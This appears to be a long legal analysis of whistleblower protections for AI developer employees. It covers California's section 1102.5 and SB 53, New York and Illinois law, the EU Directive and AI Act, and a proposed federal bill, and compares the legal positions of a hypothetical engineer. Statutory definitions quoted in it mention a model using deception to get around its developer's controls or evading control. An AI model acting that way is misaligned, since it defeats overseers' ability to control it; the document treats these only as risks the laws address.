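Section 1102.5 bars an employer from retaliating against an employee who discloses what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. She can tell any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. These protections apply regardless of an employee's job title, even if reporting problems is part of her job.

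An employee is protected even if she is wrong about the violation, as long as her belief was reasonable. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), an employer had fired a bartender after she complained to him about unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. An AI company therefore couldn't defeat an engineer's claim by showing that her manager had already seen the test results.

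Section 1102.5 also protects an engineer at a private company such as OpenAI who tells only her manager that the company has deceived investors, because securities fraud violates a federal statute and the section covers reports to managers. Federal securities law usually does not protect such a report.

Section 1102.5 does not protect independent contractors. AI companies often hire contractors to probe models for dangerous behavior, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The section also does not apply to an employer's rules on keeping trade secrets confidential, or to action against an employee who breaks those rules. A company could argue that its test results are trade secrets and that it fired the engineer for disclosing them. The federal trade-secret immunity might not help her, because it doesn't mention dismissal.

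The largest gap is that section 1102.5 covers only reports of legal violations. An engineer who reports that a model is dangerous is protected only if she can point to a law she thinks the company has broken. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) advised the state's expert group on AI that a new whistleblower law for AI workers would probably be redundant unless it went beyond section 1102.5, for example by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers.

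### Proving why the company fired her

Section 1102.6 sets the burden of proof. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision to punish her. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

The California Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG and said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shades so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a store. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal court applied a test from discrimination law and ruled for PPG because Lawson couldn't show that this explanation was a pretext. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1102.6 doesn't require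 employees to show pretext. An engineer with a mediocre performance review can therefore win even if the review was honest, unless the company proves that it would have fired her anyway.

A whistleblower can sue for damages without first going to an agency, generally within three years, and recover legal fees if she wins. She can instead complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within a year and seek reinstatement and lost pay. The employer may also owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that this amount would deter a company with revenue of more than $500 million, but thinks a lawsuit for damages might.

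### Who is a covered employee under SB 53?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. But Anthropic had written to the legislature in support of SB 53 and described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern.

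Even at these companies, SB 53 protects reports of danger only from covered employees. Section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that results in death, injury or property damage
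- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The Institute for Law & AI thinks this wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it expects disputes. Anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for preventing the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the people who deal with catastrophic risk. The company also writes the job descriptions, so it has some control over who is "responsible" for what. If a product engineer finds a danger while testing a feature, the company can say it never assigned her that risk.

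### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Under FindLaw's text of section 1107, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

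- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it, and lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the last exclusion because lawful government activity can still be deadly, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

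Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the law's definition of that risk includes harm that hasn't happened yet. In a December 2025 investigation, the San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects most warnings only after harm has occurred. This misreads the statute. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees the law covers, not what they can report.

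The thresholds still make it hard for an employee to know whether the law protects her. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. A risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would not qualify either, and neither would the risk of a cyberattack that a human directs, however large. The law requires reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, somewhat overstated the difficulty when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But an engineer who knows exactly what a model can do may have no idea how much damage it would cause.

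Damage from a cyberattack could reach $1 billion. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage. Much of that cost came from interrupted business, though, and a court might not count lost sales as damage to property.

### Permitted recipients and silencing contracts

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports to a federal authority or to the Attorney General. Inside the company, she can tell anyone with authority over her, or a fellow covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this may not matter because the federal one should count as a federal authority anyway. It is less clear whether a member of Congress does. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not on the list.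 An employee can report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5, but has no protection under SB 53 for reporting only a danger to it.

SB 53 lets covered employees use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore only partly right to criticize the lack of confidentiality for people who report to the Attorney General.

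Frontier developers may not make or enforce a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. They also may not enter into a contract that prevents the employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5. That older section forbids policies that block such reports but doesn't mention contracts.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could have kept the ban on public criticism in its exit agreements if it had made an exception for reports to the permitted recipients. The law's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, so someone who reports a danger after resigning may have no protection. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 also doesn't mention companies taking back equity, though taking it from a covered employee because of a protected report would probably count as retaliation.

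Companies have to tell covered employees about these rights, either through notices at work and equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or in writing once a year with an acknowledgment from each employee. A company that has sent an engineer this notice each year will struggle to argue in a later dispute that she was never a covered employee, unless it sends the same notice to everyone.

### The anonymous channel at large developers

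A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

The internal channel for anonymous reports that SB 53 requires partly meets the request in the "Right to Warn" letter, which called for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organization. But SB 53 only says the process must be "reasonable" and doesn't define the word. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could put its own lawyers in charge, although their duty is to the company. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who made a report. If only a few people are allowed to use the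 channel and only two of them saw a particular test, the company can probably guess who reported it.

An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that a danger exists, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

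### What a fired employee can win under SB 53

The burden of proof matches section 1102.6, and a covered employee who wins can recover her legal fees.

She can also ask a court for a temporary injunction, an order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. It must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The injunction stays in force if the company appeals. For someone whose career depends on access to unreleased models, an injunction could matter more than damages several years later. Employees who sue under section 1102.5 can seek similar orders.

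SB 53 is less clear about what money employees can recover. Luskin complains that it doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Another section of the Labor Code preserves damages claims for violations of section 1102.5, but it applies only to the chapter containing that section, and SB 53's protections are in a new chapter. Still, Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, tells companies in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that covered employees can sue for damages. That is probably right, since SB 53 refers to civil actions under its whistleblower section and provides for attorney's fees for employees who win them.

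Luskin also notes that SB 53 allows companies to send claims to arbitration. California could not easily have banned this, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws against arbitration agreements.

A common-law claim for wrongful discharge may serve some workers better than SB 53. Since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California employees have been able to sue an employer that fires them for reasons contrary to public policy, and they can seek punitive damages. The policy has to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. An engineer who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 could argue that the law establishes a public policy in favor of warning about catastrophic risks. The company would reply that the legislature chose to protect only covered employees.

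### How SB 53 extends section 1102.5

SB 53 also helps employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee", because it makes some safety failures illegal. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its assessments of those risks. It must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

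Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

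Any employee who has reasonable cause to believe her company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees its definition doesn't cover. Before 2026, a product engineer who discovered that her company had skipped a promised safety test had to find a consumer protection or securities law the company might have broken. If the company is a large frontier developer and the test was part of its published framework, she can now report the skipped test itself as a violation.

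An engineer's protection therefore depends on what her company chose to promise. The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects but, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, it doesn't set particular standards. If the framework says "We will test each model for autonomous cyberattacks before release," she can report a skipped test, but "We consider cyber risks when appropriate" gives her very little to report. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

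The expert group's draft seemed to protect reports of risks only when they also involved a breach of company policy. Bullock and Arnold argued that this limit would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and protecting covered employees whether or not the company has broken it. But other workers still have fewer violations to report if the framework is vague.

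### How the bill changed before it passed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had tried to regulate advanced AI the year before with SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and appointed the expert group. The group's final report, published in June 2025, suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about more than violations of law. The July version of SB 53, as analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have protected far more people who made such reports than the final law does.

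| | Version of July 8, 2025 | Law signed on September 29, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
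| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |

The lower casualty threshold was the only change in the table that widened protection. The San Francisco Public Press traces much of the narrowing to amendments between 2 and 5 September. The legislature also added the exclusion for lawful federal activity that week. When the newspaper asked Wiener to explain the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details. It later emailed to ask which organizations and people had been involved, and a spokesperson replied that the office could not answer.

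Removing contractors' protection affects people who are especially likely to discover a danger. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill no longer protected outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig still advises developers to check their contractors' agreements, because California defines "employee" broadly and sometimes treats two companies as joint employers of the same worker.

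### Should more employees be able to report a danger?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower definition to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that covering too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that companies worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes.

The concern about disputes has some merit, since each additional protected person is another potential plaintiff. The concern about trade secrets is weaker, because limiting protection to safety staff adds little to existing safeguards. SB 53 protects reports only to officials and to people inside the company, so an engineer who gives secrets to a competitor has no protection under it, whatever her job. The Attorney General must also consider trade secrets before passing a report to other parts of government.

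A better argument for the limit is that safety staff are more likely to understand the risks they report. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage, but still lists the narrow definition among the law's weaknesses. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, supported an early version of the bill and told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower version was "concerning". Even if safety staff understand a danger best, a company should not be allowed to fire a product engineer who found it first.

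The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that California's existing whistleblower law already covered AI and that SB 53 created a special standard for one industry, with terms too subjective to apply consistently. They also claimed, incorrectly, that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Its retaliation section covers reports of fraud and securities violations, so they overlooked dangers that break no law.

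Wiener called SB 53's protection for workers who report such dangers "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads already protect workers, including contractors, who report hazards. SB 53 gave AI workers in California new protections, but many workers in those industries have broader rights.

The Institute for Law & AI calls SB 53's whistleblower provisions a "partial success". The law creates new violations that any employee can report, and the institute sees more value in this than critics such as Luskin do. Its most serious doubt is whether the state could act on a report. If a covered employee warns the Attorney General of a catastrophic risk and the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change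 its behavior. The institute therefore wants both offices to hire or consult people who can judge such warnings.

### The law's first year

Little is public about how SB 53 is used, partly because of how the legislature wrote it. Companies must give notices to their covered employees but don't have to publish them. The Attorney General's yearly reports on whistleblowers, which begin on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymized totals and similar summary information about reports from covered employees. They won't include a product engineer who reports a framework violation under section 1102.5, so a low number could mean that few people spoke up or that those who did weren't covered employees.

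Workers who say they were fired for raising AI safety concerns can sue in a California court without relying on SB 53. In June 2026, for example, Devin Kim, a former engineer and manager at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his safety proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court had tested Kim's account when he filed.

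SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job. His complaint says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This wording ties a general safety concern to illegal conduct, as a section 1102.5 claim would require. But that section protects information that discloses a violation, so xAI could answer that Kim only predicted one. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered him, he could have argued that he was reporting the danger itself.

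### The engineer under California law

The table applies if the engineer works for a large frontier developer in California and her beliefs are reasonable. It compares her legal position as a product engineer with what it would be if she had a safety role that made her a covered employee.

| Version | Product engineer | Engineer in a safety role |
|---|---|---|
| A: no law broken; she tells a federal agency | Usually no protection | SB 53, if the danger meets its thresholds |
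| B: the company misled investors; she tells the authorities | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5, and SB 53 if the false statement concerned catastrophic risk |
| C: the company breached its safety framework; she tells the authorities | Section 1102.5 | Both statutes |
| D: she tells a journalist | Neither statute protects the disclosure | Neither statute protects the disclosure |

In version A, a safety role makes the most difference. The product engineer could rely on section 1102.5 only if she also reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal, even if she was wrong. If she had a safety role, SB 53 would protect her for reporting the danger itself to a federal agency. She would need reasonable grounds to think the model could attack outside systems without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control, and that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more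 than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. SB 53 would not protect her if she thought the model could only disrupt a few small companies.

In version B, section 1102.5 protects the product engineer from the moment she tells her manager, even at a private company. In version C, she has a strong claim because the company's breach of its own framework is illegal. Her claim would be much weaker at a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, which doesn't have to publish or follow a framework. It would also be weaker if Congress or a court displaced SB 53, because the breach might then not violate any law.

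In version D, neither statute protects the disclosure to the journalist, even if the engineer has a safety role and believes disaster is imminent. Her earlier warning to her manager may still be protected if she reported a violation, or if she was a covered employee and reported a catastrophic danger. If the company fires her the day after the article appears, she can argue that the warning contributed to the decision. The company will answer that it would have fired anyone who gave confidential test results to the press.

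## What do New York, Illinois and the European Union protect?

California's SB 53 protects only some employees in one industry when they report dangers that break no law. New York and Illinois protect such reports in every industry through general whistleblower laws. The European Union (EU) also has a general whistleblower law. It covers breaches of EU rules, and in August 2026 the EU extended it to its rules on AI.

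### New York's Labor Law section 740

Section 740 used to protect very few people, because an employee had to report a violation of law that also endangered the public. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected the claim of an employee who had objected to alleged fraudulent billing of New York City, because it did not threaten public health or safety.

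Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York's whistleblower law in October 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021). The amendment took effect the following January and protects employees who report either a violation or a danger. One aim was to protect people who report offenses such as tax evasion, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. But the amendment also protects an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

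New York Labor Law Section 740 protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an "activity, policy or practice of the employer" that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The current text appears in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. Unlike SB 53, the law sets no minimum number of deaths, and it applies regardless of the employee's job duties. It also covers former employees and independent contractors who are not employers themselves. A freelancer who attacks models to find their weaknesses therefore has protection in New York that California's legislature removed from SB 53.

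The danger has to come from an employer's activity, policy or practice. A company could argue that a model's ability to break into computers is none of these. An engineer would do better to complain about what the company does with the model, such as planning to release it or testing it on a network connected to the internet.

Under Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, an employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, courts, prosecutors and any federal, state or local agency. The federal center that tests AI models is therefore a public body under Section 740, although no federal statute forbids a company to fire someone simply for contacting it. Section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a dangerous practice, so an engineer could decline to work on a legal but dangerous release.

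Under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, an employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. It can also make the employee pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact. Section 740 doesn't mention NDAs, so she would have to argue that a threat to enforce one against her was itself retaliation.

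### Telling the employer first

An employee who goes to a public body normally has protection only if she first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gave the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The law doesn't define how long that is. She can skip this step if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
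- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a minor's welfare
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to anyone
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem

The exception for imminent danger is risky to rely on, because its wording requires the danger to actually exist. An engineer who bypassed her manager may be unprotected if a court later decides that the danger wasn't imminent, however reasonable her fear was. She is safer if her manager has seen the test results and decided to release the model anyway, because then she needs only a reasonable belief that he won't act.

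Telling the employer first gives the company a chance to fix a flaw quickly and keeps technical secrets inside it for longer, but it also identifies the engineer. This requirement is almost the reverse of the one in the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people only after they have reported to the SEC. An engineer in New York who thinks a dangerous release also deceives investors should tell her manager and then write to the SEC, ideally before the company has time to dismiss her.

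### The RAISE Act

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provision. An early version would have required companies to tell employees about their rights and allowed whistleblowers to ask a court for an injunction, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

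Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of California's SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger terms. The rewritten bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties but leaves out its employee protections and creates no private right of action. None of the ten sections listed in the codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with retaliation.

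This matters less because New York's section 740 already protects more people than SB 53 does. But New York's workers lack an anonymous reporting channel inside the company and an express ban on contracts that stop them from reporting.

The RAISE Act gives AI workers more violations to report. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An employee who reasonably believes her company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 740 without showing that anyone is in danger.

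The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will accept incident reports from the public. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, so the reporting form may not suit an engineer who wants to warn of future harm. She could still write to the office, and section 740 would treat her letter as a report to a public body.

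### The Attorney General's appeal

New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers for tips on 17 September 2026 but named no company and announced no investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. Mondaq notes that her office cited the RAISE Act, the state's data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans hacking. The federal law could matter if a model has broken into another company's systems, but its ban on unauthorized access requires intent, which would be hard to show if the developer did not expect the break-in.

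James can offer confidentiality and lawyers who can sue a company that has broken the law, but she can't promise that workers will keep their jobs. A tip to her office counts as a report to a public body, but a worker who sends one without first telling a supervisor is protected only if one of the five exceptions applies. A worker who has already complained internally has the strongest legal position but is also the easiest to identify. If the company fires her, she has to sue under section 740 herself, because the section gives the Attorney General no role in enforcing it.

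### Illinois's Whistleblower Act

Since January 2025, Illinois's Whistleblower Act, as amended by Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, has protected an employee who reports a practice that she believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", even if the practice is legal. Some commentators wrongly say that New York is the only state that protects reports of lawful dangers. The Institute for Law & AI cites Illinois's law as an example of this kind of protection, and AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) refers to "a few states" with the standard. Maine also protects employees who report practices that put anyone's health or safety at risk.

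Illinois law is more generous than New York's in several ways. An employee needs only an honest belief, whereas the previous version of the Illinois law required reasonable cause. She can report to a government or law enforcement agency without telling her employer, or internally to a supervisor, principal officer or board member.

The company has a defense only if it acted "solely" on grounds unrelated to the worker's report. A company that fired an engineer partly for poor performance and partly for her warning would seem to have no defense. She can recover her job, back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in damages and a further $10,000 penalty, which the company pays to her. The state's Attorney General can also investigate and sue, and retaliation is a misdemeanor.

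New York's law is better than Illinois's for some workers. Illinois protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity only if she believes that taking part would break the law, so an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous but legal release may have no claim. Unlike New York, Illinois also excludes contractors who run an independent business, work without the company's control and do work outside its usual business or premises.

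### What SB 315 adds in Illinois

Illinois has also passed a law for AI companies, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

Its main whistleblower section closely follows SB 53, including the narrow definition of a covered employee and the thresholds for a catastrophic risk. This adds little protection for someone who reports a danger, because the Whistleblower Act already protects every employee who does so, with a less demanding test of belief and no catastrophic-risk threshold. The new law expressly leaves the older one in place.

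The new section mainly adds rules for companies. They may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making protected reports, and they must tell these employees about their rights. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California also requires the notices and the internal channel. But SB 53 lets employees sue over its whistleblower rules, while Illinois's AI law expressly creates no private right of action. An engineer fired in Illinois would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead. The AI law's civil penalties don't cover retaliation or contracts that silence employees, and it is unclear who could act against a company that merely put a forbidden clause in its contracts. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it refers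 to section 30, which has nothing to do with such reports, instead of section 20, apparently by mistake.

A sentence near the end of SB 315 may matter more. It adds a ban on retaliation against any employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. The Whistleblower Act's bans on retaliation for reporting dangers all specify who must receive the report. This one doesn't, so it might protect an engineer who reveals a violation to a journalist. A court could still decide that the legislature meant to protect only reports to the usual recipients. It could also decide that the ban covers only actual violations because, unlike the older bans, it doesn't mention a good-faith belief.

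### The EU Whistleblower Directive

Directive 2019/1937 requires the EU's 27 member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, data protection and financial services. It covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants. To qualify for protection, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the Directive covers it. They can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to.

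The Directive has three channels:

- **Internal:** A company with at least 50 workers must provide a confidential channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that.
- **Official:** A worker can go to a national authority or the responsible EU body without telling her company first. National authorities have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
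- **Public:** A worker can go to the press if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action in time. She can go directly to the press if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

If a worker shows she made a report and was then dismissed, the court presumes the company retaliated, and the company has to prove it had other justified grounds for dismissing her. The company can't hold her liable for breaking an NDA if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported. It also can't make her sign away these rights, including through an agreement to arbitrate future disputes.

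### Article 87 and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU relies on its existing Directive rather than a separate whistleblower law for AI. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, a worker had protection only if the problem also breached rules in one of the listed fields.

The protection Article 87 gives workers depends on what the AI Act requires. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including large-scale harm to public safety, and report serious incidents. A company that failed to take adequate precautions before releasing a model able to attack outside systems could therefore be breaking EU law, even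 if the same release were legal in the United States.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Workers can submit reports and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Commission can also act on what they report. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

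The tool doesn't give European employment rights to workers elsewhere. If an engineer in San Francisco used it to report a breach of the AI Act, her protection would still depend on American law. California's section 1102.5 wouldn't cover her report unless she also suspected a violation of federal, state or local law.

### Differences between EU countries

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so a dismissed engineer normally sues under her own country's law. Most governments missed the December 2021 deadline for passing such a law. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay.

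Countries can also protect more than the Directive requires. Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no law has been broken. France protects good-faith reports of a threat to the public interest. Germany generally protects only reports of crimes, certain regulatory offenses or breaches of listed laws, so an engineer in Berlin may have less protection than a colleague in Dublin who sends the same report.

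Developers can also sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter includes a promise not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. The promise covers risks as well as breaches, but the code gives workers no right to sue if a developer breaks the promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

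### The engineer's case in each jurisdiction

The table assumes that the engineer works in the jurisdiction concerned, for a large developer, and told her manager before going to anyone else.

| Version | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no law broken; she tells a government agency | Section 740, if the danger is substantial and specific | Whistleblower Act, on the same condition | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law, or national law goes further |
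| C: the company breached its safety framework; she tells the authorities | Section 740, for the breach itself from January 2027 | Whistleblower Act, for the breach itself from January 2028 | Only if she reasonably suspects that the failure also breaches EU law |
| D: she tells a journalist | Probably no protection | Possibly, if she reveals a violation of the AI law from January 2027 | Possibly, if she reveals a breach and meets the conditions for going public |

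New York and Illinois protect the engineer best in version A. They protect her even if she has no safety role and her company has no federal contract. The dispute would probably be about whether the danger is substantial and specific. Her test results would support her, but the company could answer that its safeguards make an attack unlikely. In New York, the company could also argue that she didn't give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to the agency.

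In version C, Illinois has a one-year gap because its AI law takes effect in January 2027 but doesn't require large developers to publish and follow a framework until January 2028. During that year, the engineer could report that her company had made a materially false statement about following its framework, or that the breach created a danger. In the EU, a company's failure to follow its own framework may be good evidence that it failed to mitigate a systemic risk, but the failure isn't automatically illegal.

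In version D, New York's law doesn't list journalists among the permitted recipients. The engineer could argue that she was "objecting" to a dangerous practice, since the law doesn't specify who an employee must object to. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would make the limits on recipients almost meaningless.

In the EU, she can't rely on an authority's failure to act, because she has told her manager but not an authority. She would have to show that she had reason to believe there was an imminent or manifest danger, or that going to an authority was unsafe or pointless. If the company has broken no EU law, the Directive doesn't protect her.

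She might still have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist clients' tax documents that didn't reveal anything illegal. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to 5 that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm their disclosure caused. The ruling came more than ten years after he passed on the documents.

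## What would the federal AI whistleblower bills change?

Today, an engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no law has rights that depend on her state, her job and whether her company sells to the government. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AIWPA) would give AI workers in every state the same federal claim. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a House bill with the same title and provisions.

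Congress had not passed the AIWPA by December 2026. Grassley had also tried to attach similar protections to a defense bill. Obernolte had worked on two broader AI bills that would displace some state laws, but only one would protect whistleblowers.

### Who could bring a claim

The AIWPA would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. A product engineer or a freelancer paid to attack the company's models would have the same rights as a safety researcher. SB 53, by contrast, protects only employees with certain safety responsibilities when they report a danger.

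The bill also covers almost every employer, because it sets no minimum for revenue or computing power. Neither a small startup nor a hospital that uses AI to read scans could retaliate against its staff for warning about AI.

The bill might cause disputes because its definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. If an engineer found a flaw while testing an AI feature in an email program, her company might argue that the bill didn't apply. She could answer that the danger came from the underlying model, which isn't a product of that kind.

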